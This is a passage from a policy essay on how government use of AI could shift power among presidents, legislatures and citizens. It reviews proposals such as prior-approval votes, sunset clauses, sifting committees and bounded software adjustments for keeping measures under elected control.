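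A model's prediction of what a politician wants may also be wrong. In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a conversation with Rozenshtein, Goldsmith raises the case of a second American strike on a suspected drug boat in September 2025. President Trump later said he would not have wanted it. Rozenshtein, from what he knew of Trump, thought the president would certainly have ordered it, provided it caused no bad publicity. A model trained on Trump's public statements might well have made the same guess.

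Goldsmith also points out that officials learn things from each other that the president doesn't know. Reading their evidence may change the president's mind, but the model predicts what the president thought before reading it.

Rozenshtein replies that the model only has to do better than the officials it replaces. Suppose officials now decide 700 of 1,000 minor cases as the president would, and the model would decide 800 that way. Using the model would increase the president's control, even though it would decide 200 cases differently than the president would. That is a fair answer about control, but it doesn't show who could explain the 1,000 decisions.

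The White House's checks would also miss some kinds of error. If the model misjudges every fisheries case, and these make up 1% of all cases, a random sample of 50 has a 60% chance of containing none of them. The staff who choose the sample and decide how much weight to give an old speech could gain a good deal of the president's real authority.

The law reserves some decisions for the president. *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (DiNapoli, 2026) notes that, according to the Justice Department's legal advisers, only the president may decide whether to approve a bill. Such limits would not prevent a model from settling the thousands of small matters that presidents already delegate.

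DiNapoli expects presidents to gain more from receiving information from departments than from passing their preferences down to them. A model in the Oval Office could draw on data from every department and advise the president directly. The president would still make the decisions, so someone could explain them. Cabinet members would lose influence because the president would depend less on what they chose to report. Goldsmith suggests that they might gain influence if, for example, a president who trusted the defence secretary's expertise had the department's model trained on the secretary's views.

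Goldsmith doubts that the US government has the competence to build any of this within three to five years. Rozenshtein accepts that it could take a long time, but argues that even a 10% increase in a president's power would matter a great deal.

### How presidents could gain on Congress

Rozenshtein describes four other ways in which AI could strengthen presidents, mostly at the expense of Congress and the courts. For example, frequent AI-assisted attacks could make emergency powers permanent. A president could also flood the public with personalised messages during a congressional investigation, since American free-speech law doesn't limit how much the government says. Secrecy could hide military systems that even their operators do not understand, as in Rozenshtein's story of the automated cyber-attack.

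The fourth is complete enforcement, which could change the effect of a law without a vote. Suppose Congress sets a fine of $1,000 for each break a lorry driver misses, expecting inspectors to catch one case in a hundred. A driver who misses ten breaks a year pays $100 a year on average. If software in every cab reports every missed break, the same driver pays $10,000. Congress never voted for such a heavy penalty, but the president could veto a bill to reduce it.

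Rozenshtein thinks Congress wrote many harsh penalties assuming that prosecutors and inspectors would use their judgement, so more control over officials can reduce Congress's power.

### What officials do besides obey

*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) sets out a research agenda on the checks that could disappear if AI systems replaced human staff. Officials can refuse an unlawful order. The law protects them if they refuse, and a later administration may prosecute them if they obey. Officials also leak information, and Congress and the public learned of the My Lai massacre in Vietnam and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq because people inside the government spoke up.

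An abuse of power is more likely to be exposed when more people have to help with it. Suppose each person involved has a 1% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. If the abuse needs 200 people, the chance that at least one of them exposes it is about 87%. If software does most of the work and only five people are needed, the chance is about 5%.

Human officials can also be slow enough for courts to intervene. If officials need three weeks to cancel 10,000 permits, the permit holders can ask a court to stop them. If software cancels the permits overnight, the holders can only sue for compensation, which is hard to win from the federal government. O'Keefe and colleagues add that software acting online may not be identified as the government's, so the people it harms may not know whom to sue.

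Human officials have a mixed record, however. Sandra Palmen warned her superiors about Dutch childcare benefits in 2017, but the public did not learn of her warning until 2020. Officials can also delay a lawful policy that voters supported. Losing human staff would do the most harm under a leader who gave unlawful orders, but it might do some good if staff were blocking lawful ones.

Software does not have to be more obedient than people. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether developers could build government systems that report abuses to Congress, answer its subpoenas or comply automatically with court orders. These questions are still open, and a president could veto a law requiring such features.

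O'Keefe and colleagues also concede that AI has not yet fundamentally transformed the executive branch. They expect government to keep adopting software more slowly than private companies, and say they don't know how quickly or dramatically this will change.

### Safeguards that a later government inherits

A government that wants to use AI responsibly will probably require records and standard checks. In *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, Peterson (2026) warns that the next government could learn to exploit them.

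Suppose a tax authority uses AI to review proposals to audit charities. The software passes a proposal if the stated reasons meet certain criteria, and otherwise flags it for further review. A new government that wanted to harass charities supporting its opponents would once have had to persuade many auditors, some of whom might have refused or talked to a journalist. Now its appointees can rewrite the reasons for each audit until the software passes the proposal, and the file will show that the audit met the criteria.

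In Peterson's model, the government needs only one abuse that passes the check and lasts long enough to do damage. If each attempt has a probability q of achieving this, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, at least one of five attempts will succeed about 10% of the time, and at least one of 50 about 64% of the time. The 50 attempts could all be at one agency, or five at each of ten agencies that use similar software. Standard criteria also raise the chance that each attempt succeeds, because wording that passes once will probably pass again.

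Standard checks still make open lawbreaking harder, so Peterson expects them to help at first but to do harm beyond some point. The made-up figures below show how this could happen under a new government that wants to escape democratic limits.

| Standardisation | Open abuse succeeds | Abuse that passes the checks succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 10% | 55% |
| Medium | 20% | 20% | 36% |
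| High | 15% | 40% | 49% |

Peterson separates records that help outsiders see what happened from criteria that help insiders predict what will pass, so the remedy is not to keep fewer records. A legislature could demand the records, limit how many versions officials may submit, put the reviewers outside the agency, and let courts reverse abuses quickly. But these protections need laws, staff and money, and a department can expand its use of software much sooner. Peterson also expects later governments to undo only part of an expansion, because public services will have come to depend on it.

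Clearer criteria might also leave fewer doubtful cases to exploit. Peterson accepts that the danger would shrink or disappear if the number of these cases fell fast enough. The argument is a formal model without data from any government, so it identifies a risk without measuring its size.

### Does a state that doesn't need its citizens still serve them?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is about the people's power over the state as a whole. It argues that governments serve citizens partly because citizens vote, but also because governments need their taxes and labor. Even a dictatorship needs people to staff its security services, and soldiers and police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd. States that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights.

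If AI does most of the work, governments could fund themselves by taxing AI companies and use automated surveillance and weapons to keep order. Elections might continue, and politicians might still sign laws while relying on AI systems to tell them what to pass and what existing law means. Voters would keep their formal authority, but the government could ignore them with little loss unless elections still decided who governed. *Tearing at the Seams?* (Von Knebel, 2026) similarly warns that modern democracy depends on unusual conditions that may not last.

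Kulveit and colleagues compare this future to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on taxpayers. The evidence about oil is disputed. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2008) followed the same countries over time instead of comparing oil states with others, which avoids mistaking other differences between, say, Norway and Saudi Arabia for effects of oil. It found no link between dependence on oil or minerals and the undermining of democracy. But foreign companies controlled much of the oil income until governments took over in the 1970s, so we may learn little from the earlier decades about states that live on it. Oil states still need human soldiers and officials, whom AI might replace.

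Pensioners are another reason for doubt. Most of them no longer work or serve in the army, but politicians compete hard for their votes. This suggests that voting can protect people whom the state does not otherwise need, as long as elections are fair. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that elections have stayed fair partly because governments needed other citizens to work and serve in the army.

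*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disagrees about who would lose power. It accepts that states may care less about citizens whose work has no economic value. But if AI systems do what their owners want, it argues, there is little reason for presidents and company heads to lose power too. It therefore predicts that power will end up with a small number of officials, executives and owners of capital. This is a serious objection to the idea that all of humanity would lose control, but even if it is right, voters could still lose power.

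It also argues that people could respond to gradual problems as they appear, perhaps with AI systems that represent each citizen's political interests. It further argues that there is nothing wrong in itself with leaving decisions to AI that is more competent and better motivated than politicians. Citizens might get better policies that way, but they would still need some way to remove a system, or the people in charge of it, if the policies turned out badly.

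In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for treating people as onlookers. New technology has often provoked organised resistance, from the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812 to the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Jedlička also expects countries to fare differently. The European Union, for example, has stronger worker protections than the United States and may absorb the shock better.

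These examples show that people resist, but not that they succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to help governments predict and stop unrest. Resistance would be most likely to succeed while the state still needed the people resisting.

### Why legislatures might gain

Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier expect AI to move power from the executive to the legislature. In *AI Will Write Complex Laws* (2025), they argue that legislators will use AI to write longer and more precise laws, which leave the executive less to decide.

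Legislatures delegate partly because they lack the time and expertise to settle details. Suppose Congress would normally tell the transport department to ensure "adequate rest" for lorry drivers. Congressional staff using AI might instead draft a bill that fixes the length of breaks, the exemptions and the starting date. The president would have to sign or veto the whole bill, and the department could not change the breaks later without going back to Congress. Legislatures might gain the most power in places like Vermont, where members have no paid staff.

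O'Keefe and colleagues agree that Congress could use AI in this way, but expect the executive to benefit more. A president can order every agency to adopt a system, while hundreds of members of Congress have to agree, and many would rather help their party than defend Congress. The executive also has far more tasks to automate. In Britain, ministers usually control the majority in the House of Commons, so better drafting might simply help them pass more detailed government bills.

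The length of a law is also a poor sign of how much control legislators have. If members vote for a 600-page Act that only the leadership's staff has examined, power has moved from the executive to a few party leaders, and most members have gained very little. Detailed laws also need updating more often, so a Congress that cannot find time to revise them may delegate to the executive again.

### Slow institutions

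Other writers expect most of these changes, good or bad, to take a long time. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish progress in AI from the slower work of building useful products and getting organisations to change how they operate. Factories, for example, took decades to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work.

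Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about adoption, so the very rapid improvement of AI models since they wrote does not refute it. Governments also have reasons to adopt AI slowly that factory owners did not have, such as procurement rules, civil service protections and courts.

Automation can shift power without transforming the whole government. A single model that scores every asylum application could matter more than a thousand systems that summarise emails. Rozenshtein told Goldsmith that such a model would be fairly easy to build, and that each president could make it stricter or more generous.

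The US government's attempt to assess its own staff with AI shows how uneven adoption can be. In 2025 DOGE asked federal employees to report what they had done each week, and planned to have a language model judge whether their work was essential. Rozenshtein said in a lecture that DOGE carried out this plan, but he later told Goldsmith that he did not know how far it got. The technology was simple, and he described the organisation as largely "a sort of shambles".

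If adoption is slow, legislatures have more time to prepare, but Peterson's argument suggests they may waste it, because governments often build protections only after a visible failure.

### Evidence to look for

Researchers could test whether AI gives leaders more control over officials by comparing similar offices after a change of president. Suppose some asylum offices use a model tuned to the president's policy and others do not. If the model increases the president's control, decisions in the offices that use it should change sooner after the inauguration and differ less from office to office. Obscure subjects would be a better test than asylum, because officials everywhere already know what a president thinks about asylum.

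The mandate argument needs a further test. Researchers could give a president or minister the full files on a random sample of cases and compare the leader's decisions with the model's predictions. If leaders often changed their minds after reading the files, the model would be a poor substitute for their judgement, however well it predicted their first reaction.

To find out whether Congress is losing information, inspectors would have to investigate a random sample of programmes and check how many of the abuses they found Congress already knew about. Counting leaks would not be enough, because a fall in leaks might mean only that there was less wrongdoing to expose.

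Sanders and Schneier's forecast is easier to check. For each new policy, researchers could list the main choices, such as the length of drivers' breaks and the exemptions, and note whether the legislature settled them in the Act or left them to the agency. If legislatures are gaining power, the share settled in Acts should grow. Researchers could then ask ordinary members whether they knew about those choices when they voted.

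Peterson predicts that, after a change of government, actions that pass official checks but provoke public protest should be more common where AI handles more decisions by standard criteria. The effect should be strongest where officials can quickly revise and resubmit a proposal. Agency records might show officials resubmitting the same proposal many times with slightly different reasons. Peterson also predicts that governments that expand these systems in a crisis should later cut them back only partly.

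Kulveit and colleagues' claim will take longest to test. Researchers could follow countries over time, as Haber and Menaldo did for oil, and see whether governments pay less attention to public opinion as more of their tax revenue comes from AI companies. By the time the results were clear, voters might find it hard to reverse the change.

Rozenshtein reports that the number of uses of generative AI in the US government rose ninefold in a year. Such counts are not enough to judge how fast governments are adopting AI, because they don't measure how many decisions AI changed. An agency could measure this by having staff decide a random sample of cases without the software and comparing the results.

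## Procedures that make measures wait for elected officials

If governments adopt AI slowly, legislatures have time to decide in advance which measures must wait for them. They can reserve some decisions for themselves, require a vote before certain rules take effect, or limit how far software may change a policy on its own. All of these procedures have drawbacks, usually delay, and ministers and agencies can get around most of them.

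### Decisions only a legislature may make

In the United States, the non-delegation doctrine forbids Congress to give away its legislative power, but Congress can let an agency make binding rules if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The Supreme Court has found that only two statutes failed this test, both in 1935. One let the president approve codes of "fair competition" for entire industries, with almost no standards for what the codes should contain.

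Critics of delegation hoped that *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) would produce a stricter test. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) charges phone companies a percentage of their revenue to subsidise services for poor and rural customers, among others. Congress told it to collect a "sufficient" amount but set no rate or maximum. Consumers' Research, a non-profit organisation, argued that Congress had to set a number. The Court disagreed by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that "sufficient" sets a maximum as well as a minimum, so the FCC must raise enough to pay for the subsidies and no more. She added that a numerical limit could be worthless, because a law letting the FCC raise any amount up to $5 trillion would pass the critics' test.

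A commentary in the Yale Journal on Regulation concludes that the Court is losing interest in reviving the doctrine, probably because it has found other ways to limit agencies. One is the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic or political importance.

Germany's Constitutional Court demands more of legislatures, requiring them to settle "essential" matters by statute, especially those that affect basic rights. In 2003 the court held that the state of Baden-Württemberg could not refuse to employ a Muslim teacher for wearing a headscarf unless a statute specifically allowed this. The court left such a ban possible but required the state parliament to debate and vote on it first, which the parliament did the following year.

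Both doctrines are meant to ensure that the legislature makes the main choice, but they do little to limit the speed or volume of rulemaking. If parliament fixed the length of lorry drivers' breaks by statute, a department's software could still write hundreds of rules about exemptions and record-keeping. Courts also work slowly. Consumers' Research challenged the FCC's charge for the first quarter of 2022, and the Supreme Court ruled in June 2025, long after the challengers had paid it. Legislatures can also evade the doctrines by passing vague laws that leave the hard choice to others.

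### Votes before major rules take effect

The REINS bill, short for "Regulations from the Executive in Need of Scrutiny", would require both houses of Congress to approve a major American rule before it takes effect. Most major rules are classed that way because they cost the economy at least $100 million a year. At present, a major rule takes effect unless Congress overturns it, which usually requires the president's agreement. Under REINS, a president could no longer put such a rule into effect and then protect it with a veto.

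Members have introduced versions of the bill in every Congress since 2009, according to Ballotpedia's *REINS Act*. The House passed one by 221 votes to 210 in 2023, but the Senate has never passed any version. Republicans then tried to put the main provisions into the 2025 budget law, which needed only a simple majority in the Senate. The Senate's adviser on procedure struck out key parts because they did not fit the budget rules, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *Who Signs Off on Major Rules*. As a separate bill, REINS would need 60 votes in the Senate, and E&E News' *GOP renews deregulation push despite megalaw loss* rates its chances of getting them as slim. The bill will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027. Its sponsors are Republicans, so a Democratic Congress is unlikely to revive it.

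A bill from January 2026 would extend prior approval to major executive orders. FastDemocracy's *HR 6971* (2026) lists it as referred to committee. Without this change, a president who needed a vote for a rule might try to achieve the same result by executive order.

The main drawback of prior approval is that a legislature can kill a rule by doing nothing. Fifty-nine unions, campaign groups and other organisations made this objection in NCLC's *Letter Opposing REINS in Reconciliation* (2026). They pointed out that Congress would have 70 days to approve each rule without changes, and that either house could block even an uncontroversial one. The Institute for Policy Integrity, quoted by Ballotpedia, warns that if one Congress had passed a law requiring an agency to make a rule by a certain date, a later Congress could in effect cancel that requirement without voting on it.

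Several states already require legislators to approve some rules before they take effect. Since 2010, Florida's legislature has had to ratify any rule that costs $1 million or more over five years. South Dakota adopted a similar law in March 2026, with a threshold of $3 million over two years, as Ballotpedia News reports. The John Locke Foundation's *Florida rules throttle has been working since 2010* (2018) recommends Florida's system and quotes a review of its first four years, which found that ratification had become routine and that few rules had needed it. Agencies may have written cheaper rules to avoid a vote, which would be an anticipated reaction, or they may have lowered their cost estimates without changing the rules.

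An agency could also split a rule costing $180 million into two costing $90 million each. Under REINS, the White House's regulatory office would decide which rules count as major, so the president's staff would choose what Congress votes on.

The Senate version of REINS has another gap because agencies would not need congressional approval to withdraw "costly or burdensome rules". An agency that used a tool like SweetREX to find rules to delete could repeal a major safety rule without a vote in Congress, but a later administration would need approval from both houses to restore it.

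### Letting a committee choose what needs a vote

A cost threshold is a crude guide to importance, since a cheap rule can affect basic rights. In Britain, the Act that gives ministers a power also sets how Parliament will examine their use of it. Parliament may have passed that Act decades earlier, without knowing how ministers would use the power.

A sifting committee looks briefly at every measure and picks out those that deserve a full vote. The UK Parliament committee that studied delegated powers described an early version, set up in 2018 for instruments connected with leaving the European Union. Ministers could refuse a request for a vote but had to explain why. By mid-November 2018, a Lords committee had sifted 61 proposed instruments and requested an approval vote on six, while a Commons committee had sifted 68 and requested a vote on 11. Ministers had agreed to four of the Lords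 committee's requests and six of the Commons committee's, and had yet to answer the rest.

The Hansard Society has proposed extending sifting to all instruments. Fowler (2023), in *Why MPs need our proposals to reform the delegated legislation system*, supports this with the example of an order that blocked Scotland's law on gender recognition. Fifty-two MPs from five parties signed a motion against it, but the time limit passed without a debate. Under the Society's plan, a committee of both Houses could have required active approval of the order. A permanent committee of MPs would then have questioned the minister, and members could have proposed amendments to the motion before them.

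Sifting measures takes time away from examining them fully. If a committee receives 80 measures a week, four of them with serious faults, and has time to read 20, it will find one fault on average by reading at random. If sifting a measure takes a tenth as long as reading it, sifting all 80 takes as long as eight full readings, which leaves time for 12. If those 12 include three of the four faulty measures, the committee finds three faults instead of one. If the sift works no better than chance, it finds only 0.6 on average. With 200 measures a week, sifting would take all the committee's time.

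The members who sift measures also depend on information they can read quickly. If they rely on the department's own summary, the department can influence which measures they pick.

### Waiting periods and limits on numbers

A minimum waiting period gives outsiders time to find and report faults before a measure affects anyone. Some British Acts require ministers to lay an instrument in draft for a set period before making it, and major American rules normally cannot take effect for 60 days.

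A chamber can also delay a measure until the government meets certain conditions. In 2015 the House of Lords voted to delay cuts to tax credits, a benefit for people on low incomes, until the government had produced an independent analysis and a plan to protect those who would lose money. Ministers postponed the cuts and then abandoned them. A chamber that uses its power to delay may later have to defend that power. After the vote, the government commissioned a review, which proposed letting the Commons overrule the Lords on statutory instruments like the one containing the cuts.

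Waiting periods work less well when hundreds of measures wait at once. A legislature could respond by accepting only as many as it can examine. If the committee accepted 20 a week, a department with 80 ready would have to send the 20 most important and queue the other 60. Ministers would then have to set priorities, but harmless corrections might wait for months behind more urgent measures.

Britain has relied on ministers' restraint instead. In 2018, when the government expected to need 800 to 1,000 instruments for Brexit, the leader of the Commons, Andrea Leadsom, told the committee that ministers were managing their flow. The REINS bill would make agencies offset the annual cost of each new rule by changing old ones. This requirement would not limit the number of low-cost rules or repeals.

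Departments could evade a limit on the number of instruments by putting 20 policies into one. Rejecting such a bundle can have lasting effects. In 2017 Congress overturned a long FCC rule on broadband privacy that included a part on data breaches. Seven years later, the agency updated its separate rules on telling customers about breaches, and industry groups objected that Congress had barred the update. Yale Journal on Regulation's *Congress Disapproved an Omnibus Rule* (2026) warns that a federal appeals court may treat every line of the old rule as permanently barred.

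A Senate bill would let Congress overturn several agency actions with one resolution (Quiñones, 2026, *Committee sets vote on regulations, permitting bills*). This would save time if an administration finished hundreds of rules in its last months. But a member who opposed 28 of the 30 rules in a resolution would have to vote to overturn all 30 or keep them all.

### Expiry dates and what happens when they arrive

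A sunset clause ends a measure on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This gives legislators a second chance to examine something they passed in a hurry or never read. *Unpacking State Legislative Vetoes* (Clinger and Seifter, 2023) classes sunset laws, like REINS, as a form of ratification.

Expiry dates have a mixed record. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate warrant for each target. Congress passed it in 2008 with an expiry date and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. In 2024 the House split 212 to 212 on whether to require a warrant for searching the collected messages for Americans' communications, so the proposal failed, and Congress extended the power for only two years. In May 2026 the Senate was considering a bill to extend it for three more years, according to wtfvote.us (2026),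 which tracks legislation.

Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 gave MPs a vote every six months on whether its temporary powers should continue, but scrutiny was limited. At the first vote, in September 2020, MPs had 90 minutes for debate and could only keep or end the powers as a whole. They kept them by 330 votes to 24.

An expiry date meant to strengthen the legislature can instead give power to the governor, as happened in Idaho. The state has required legislative approval of rules for decades (Cato Institute, 2024), and its rules used to expire every year unless the legislature extended them, normally with a single bill for the whole rulebook. In 2019 the two chambers disagreed over how to approve rules and adjourned without passing the bill. Governor Brad Little then decided which rules to reissue temporarily and which to let lapse. This gave him a chance to rewrite thousands of pages of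 rules.

Texas has had more success. A commission made up mainly of legislators, with its own staff, reviews most state agencies about every 12 years, before their legal authority runs out. The legislature has abolished dozens of agencies since 1977 and changed many others. These examples are too few to show how often expiry dates lead to real re-examination, but they suggest that re-examination is more likely when somebody has prepared an alternative and legislators can change the measure as well as renew it. Researchers could test this by comparing the text of measures before and after each renewal. Renewal rates alone would not be enough, because legislators could renew a measure out of either approval or indifference.

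Expiry dates also create work. If ministers make 3,000 instruments a year and each expires after five years, from the sixth year Parliament faces up to 3,000 renewals a year on top of 3,000 new instruments. Software could draft all the renewals in an afternoon, which would make it tempting to pass them together, as Idaho did.

### A charge that moves by 5% a quarter

Legislatures can also let software adjust a policy within limits and require a vote before it goes further. Suppose Parliament approves a charge of £10 for each lorry journey through a congested area. Software may raise or lower the charge by up to 5% every quarter to keep traffic moving. If it always chooses the largest increase, the charge after n quarters is

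£10 × 1.05ⁿ.

| Quarters since the vote | Charge | Increase since the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £10.00 | 0% |
| 1 | £10.50 | 5% |
| 2 | £11.03 | about 10% |
| 4 | £12.16 | about 22% |
| 8 | £14.77 | about 48% |
| 20 | £26.53 | about 165% |

Four permitted increases of 5% raise the charge by about 22%, because each applies to a charge that has already risen. After five years, hauliers would be paying more than two and a half times what Parliament approved, even though the software had always stayed within its limit.

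Parliament could prevent this with a second limit, measured from the last vote. If the charge had to stay within 10% of the approved £10, the software could raise it to £10.50 and then to £11. A further rise would need a vote, perhaps after only six months. Parliament should also decide what happens if it does not vote. The department has more reason to explain the increase if the charge falls back to £10 than if it stays at £11, when the department keeps the increase and may be in no hurry to ask for a vote.

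The FCC's charge on phone companies is a real example of quarterly adjustment, though its formula is ordinary arithmetic. Each quarter the agency divides the programme's expected costs by the companies' expected revenue. The rate rose from just under 6% in early 2000 to 25.2% in early 2022, but the average rise was only about 1.7% a quarter, so a quarterly limit of 5% would have done little to stop it. The rate rose mainly because the revenue it applied to shrank. The programme's cost grew little, from $7.4 billion in 1999, adjusted for inflation, to $8.4 billion in 2024. If Congress had been required to vote whenever the rate had risen 10% since its last vote, it would have voted about 15 times in 22 years, a manageable number.

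With such a limit, the subsidies would have run short whenever Congress failed to act. A legislature can use a standard like "sufficient" as well as a limit. The standard avoids this problem, but somebody has to judge whether the agency has met it, whereas anyone can check whether a charge has passed £11.

Bounds are easy to evade if they cover only one number. The software could leave the charge at £11 but start counting a return trip as two journeys, which would double what hauliers paid. To prevent this, Parliament would also have to set the definition of a journey, or require a vote to change it. The UK Parliament committee found a similar weakness in powers that need an approval vote only the first time ministers use them. Ministers might later use the same powers to make much larger changes with almost no scrutiny.

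It also matters whose approval the law requires. A private company prepares the FCC's projections, and Consumers' Research complained that the agency rubber-stamped them. The Court replied that the agency's approval was enough, "regardless of how freely given". A legislature that wants officials to examine each quarterly change will have to say so in the law.

### Who may skip the wait in an emergency

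Some measures cannot wait for a vote, so all these procedures need an exception, and governments may come to rely on it. American agencies can skip public comment on a rule if they have "good cause". In 2012 the Government Accountability Office reported that agencies had published about 35% of major rules between 2003 and 2010 without first proposing them for comment. They most often cited good cause, although Congress had set short deadlines for some of the rules.

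A common solution is to let the measure take effect at once but end it unless the legislature approves it soon afterwards. British ministers imposed the first Covid lockdown in England this way on 26 March 2020. MPs did not debate the regulations until 4 May, 39 days later, after ministers had amended them. Following complaints from MPs, the government promised to hold votes before major national restrictions took effect wherever possible. MPs were able to vote before the second lockdown, which the government announced on 31 October. They approved it by 516 votes to 38 on 4 November, and it began the next day.

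Only a named minister, not the software or the staff who run it, should be able to use the emergency exception. The minister should have to tell the legislature at once what the measure does and why it could not wait. The measure should lapse after a short, fixed period, and ministers should not be able to reissue it without a vote. Otherwise, a minister could keep it in force for almost a year by issuing 13 consecutive 28-day orders.

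The REINS bill would let a president put a major rule into effect without congressional approval for one 90-day period, for example because of an imminent threat to health. The Florida Legislature has authorised agencies to adopt emergency rules that expire if legislators do not ratify the permanent version in time.

Leaving renewal to the executive works badly. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and it was still in force more than four decades later because successive presidents renewed it every year. The law required Congress to consider every six months whether to end each emergency, but neither house voted on ending one until 2019.

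Courts can help when a government claims more power than an emergency law gives it. In the 2026 case on President Trump's tariffs, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the major questions doctrine has no exception for emergency statutes (Reason, 2026). Only two other justices joined him in relying on that doctrine, so it is less certain how the Court would treat the next emergency.

A cyber-attack may leave no time even for a minister to act. For such cases, legislators can approve in advance the conditions under which software may respond, much as Eisenhower did for his commanders, and limit the software to steps that people can undo, such as blocking a connection. They should receive a report on each use and vote again on the conditions at regular intervals.

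### When waiting does harm

Delaying a safety measure can lead to deaths. If longer breaks for lorry drivers would prevent 50 deaths a year, delaying them by 70 days would lead to about ten more deaths. The groups that signed the letter against REINS cited a rule to protect health and social care workers from violence. The US workplace safety agency began work on it in 2016 and had not formally proposed it ten years later, while serious injuries became more common. Seventy days would add little to a ten-year delay, so the groups' stronger point is that Congress might never approve the finished rule. A legislature can reduce that risk by committing to vote by a fixed date, so that members who want to stop a rule have to do so openly.

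Compulsory waiting also favours existing rules, which does not always help the same side. Many groups that oppose delaying new safety rules might welcome a delay if an agency used AI to repeal hundreds of old ones.

Legislatures can avoid much of the harm from waiting by delaying only measures that would be hard to reverse. Suppose a new rule brings benefits worth £1 million a week and a proper review takes ten weeks, so waiting for the review costs £10 million. Suppose also that the rule has a one in 20 chance of a serious fault, which the review would find. If undoing the faulty rule would cost £50 million, acting first has an expected cost of £2.5 million, so the rule should take effect at once. If undoing it would cost £1 billion, the expected cost is £50 million, and the rule should wait.

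A department in a hurry has reason to call its measure easy to reverse, so a sifting committee could judge that instead. The committee would have to consider the measure's effects on people as well as its legal text, because a family that has lost its home after a wrongly refused benefit may never recover, even though Parliament can repeal the rule in a day.

### What the proposed Manchester Compact requires

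On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. He hopes to conclude it as a "Manchester Compact" while Britain holds the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
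- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham was mainly concerned with AI that could soon improve itself without human direction, and most of the guardrails are about the companies that build it. He said elected governments should shape AI's future, but the announcement mentions no vote, waiting period, expiry date or limit on what software may change. Some detail may follow, because Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting.

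The first guardrail comes closest to a procedure, but it does not specify who must be able to step in. A government could satisfy it by letting one civil servant switch off the software that sets the lorry charge. Parliament might still have no vote on the charge, even if it doubled.

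## Giving legislatures and ministers the means to check

Delaying a measure does little good unless somebody examines it in the meantime. A committee that can read only 20 of the 80 measures it receives each week could choose the 20 more carefully, demand records that make drafts easier to check, hire experts or get a second opinion. Ministers, who sign more than they can read, could do much the same. Parliaments have tried sorting software and expert staff, but several of the other proposals have not been tested.

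### Choosing 20 measures out of 80

Suppose four of the 80 measures each week would do serious harm. A committee that reads 20 at random would find one of them on average. If software scans all 80 and flags 20, including 80% of the harmful ones, a committee that reads the flagged 20 instead would find about three in the same time.

This works only if the software doesn't raise too many false alarms. In the example, it wrongly flags about 17 of the 76 harmless measures. If it wrongly flagged half of them, it would flag about 41 measures in all, and the committee would have time to review fewer than half of those. The committee would then find about one and a half harmful measures a week, even though the software still flagged 80% of the harmful ones.

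The committee should also read a few measures that the software did not flag. If each week it reads 16 flagged measures and four unflagged ones chosen at random, it finds about 2.6 harmful measures, compared with 3.2 if it reads 20 flagged ones. But over 50 weeks it reads 200 unflagged measures, and should find two or three harmful ones among them. If it finds ten, the software is doing no better than chance.

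### Who decides what counts as harm

Whoever tells the software what to look for gains much of the committee's power to choose what to read. Suppose two of the four harmful measures impose hidden costs on small firms and the other two abolish the right to appeal. Software that looks only for costs might flag 90% of the costly measures but rank the other two last, because abolishing appeals saves money. The committee would then find 1.8 harmful measures a week, almost twice as many as by reading at random. But it would never read one that abolished appeals, whereas reading at random would find one every two weeks.

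Niu cites a case from American health care that Obermeyer and colleagues studied in 2019. A widely used algorithm was supposed to identify the patients with the greatest needs, but it measured need by the cost of their past care. It therefore gave sicker Black patients too low a priority, and this went largely unnoticed until outside researchers audited the algorithm.

The British government has built a tool to search existing laws for "disproportionate" duties to report and consult. In April 2026 a minister said the government expected all departments to use it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). In June the attorney general, Lord Hermer, said the tool had been very accurate on a small set of laws but does not indicate whether a duty is useful, also according to Parallel Parliament. Somebody in government still has to decide which duties are disproportionate,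 and some of those duties presumably require ministers to report to Parliament. A parliamentary committee could use similar software to find reporting duties that ministers had neglected.

Legislators could keep control of this choice by voting on what their own software should look for. Rey (2026), in *Governance, Data, Technology*, argues that elected members should take part in decisions about AI for research and drafting, because these tools affect their political work. Rey discusses a new survey of 118 parliamentary chambers by the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the international organisation of parliaments. According to the survey report, accountability for parliaments' use of AI "remains largely unaddressed".

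### What parliaments have tried

About 88% of parliaments now use AI, according to preliminary figures in the IPU's *Implementing AI in parliaments* (2026), but few seem to use it to find harmful measures. COSAC, the conference of EU parliaments' European affairs committees, surveyed 36 parliaments and chambers in early 2026 for its *45th Bi-annual Report*. Of these, 27 used AI tools. Eighteen mentioned drafting or summarising documents as a purpose, and only five mentioned analysing legislative proposals: both Belgian chambers, the French and Italian senates, and Malta's parliament.

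When asked about AI's benefits, 24 of 33 respondents said it saved time in drafting or research, and six said it improved access to information about legislation. These are the parliaments' own impressions. The Danish parliament said its tools were too new to judge their benefits.

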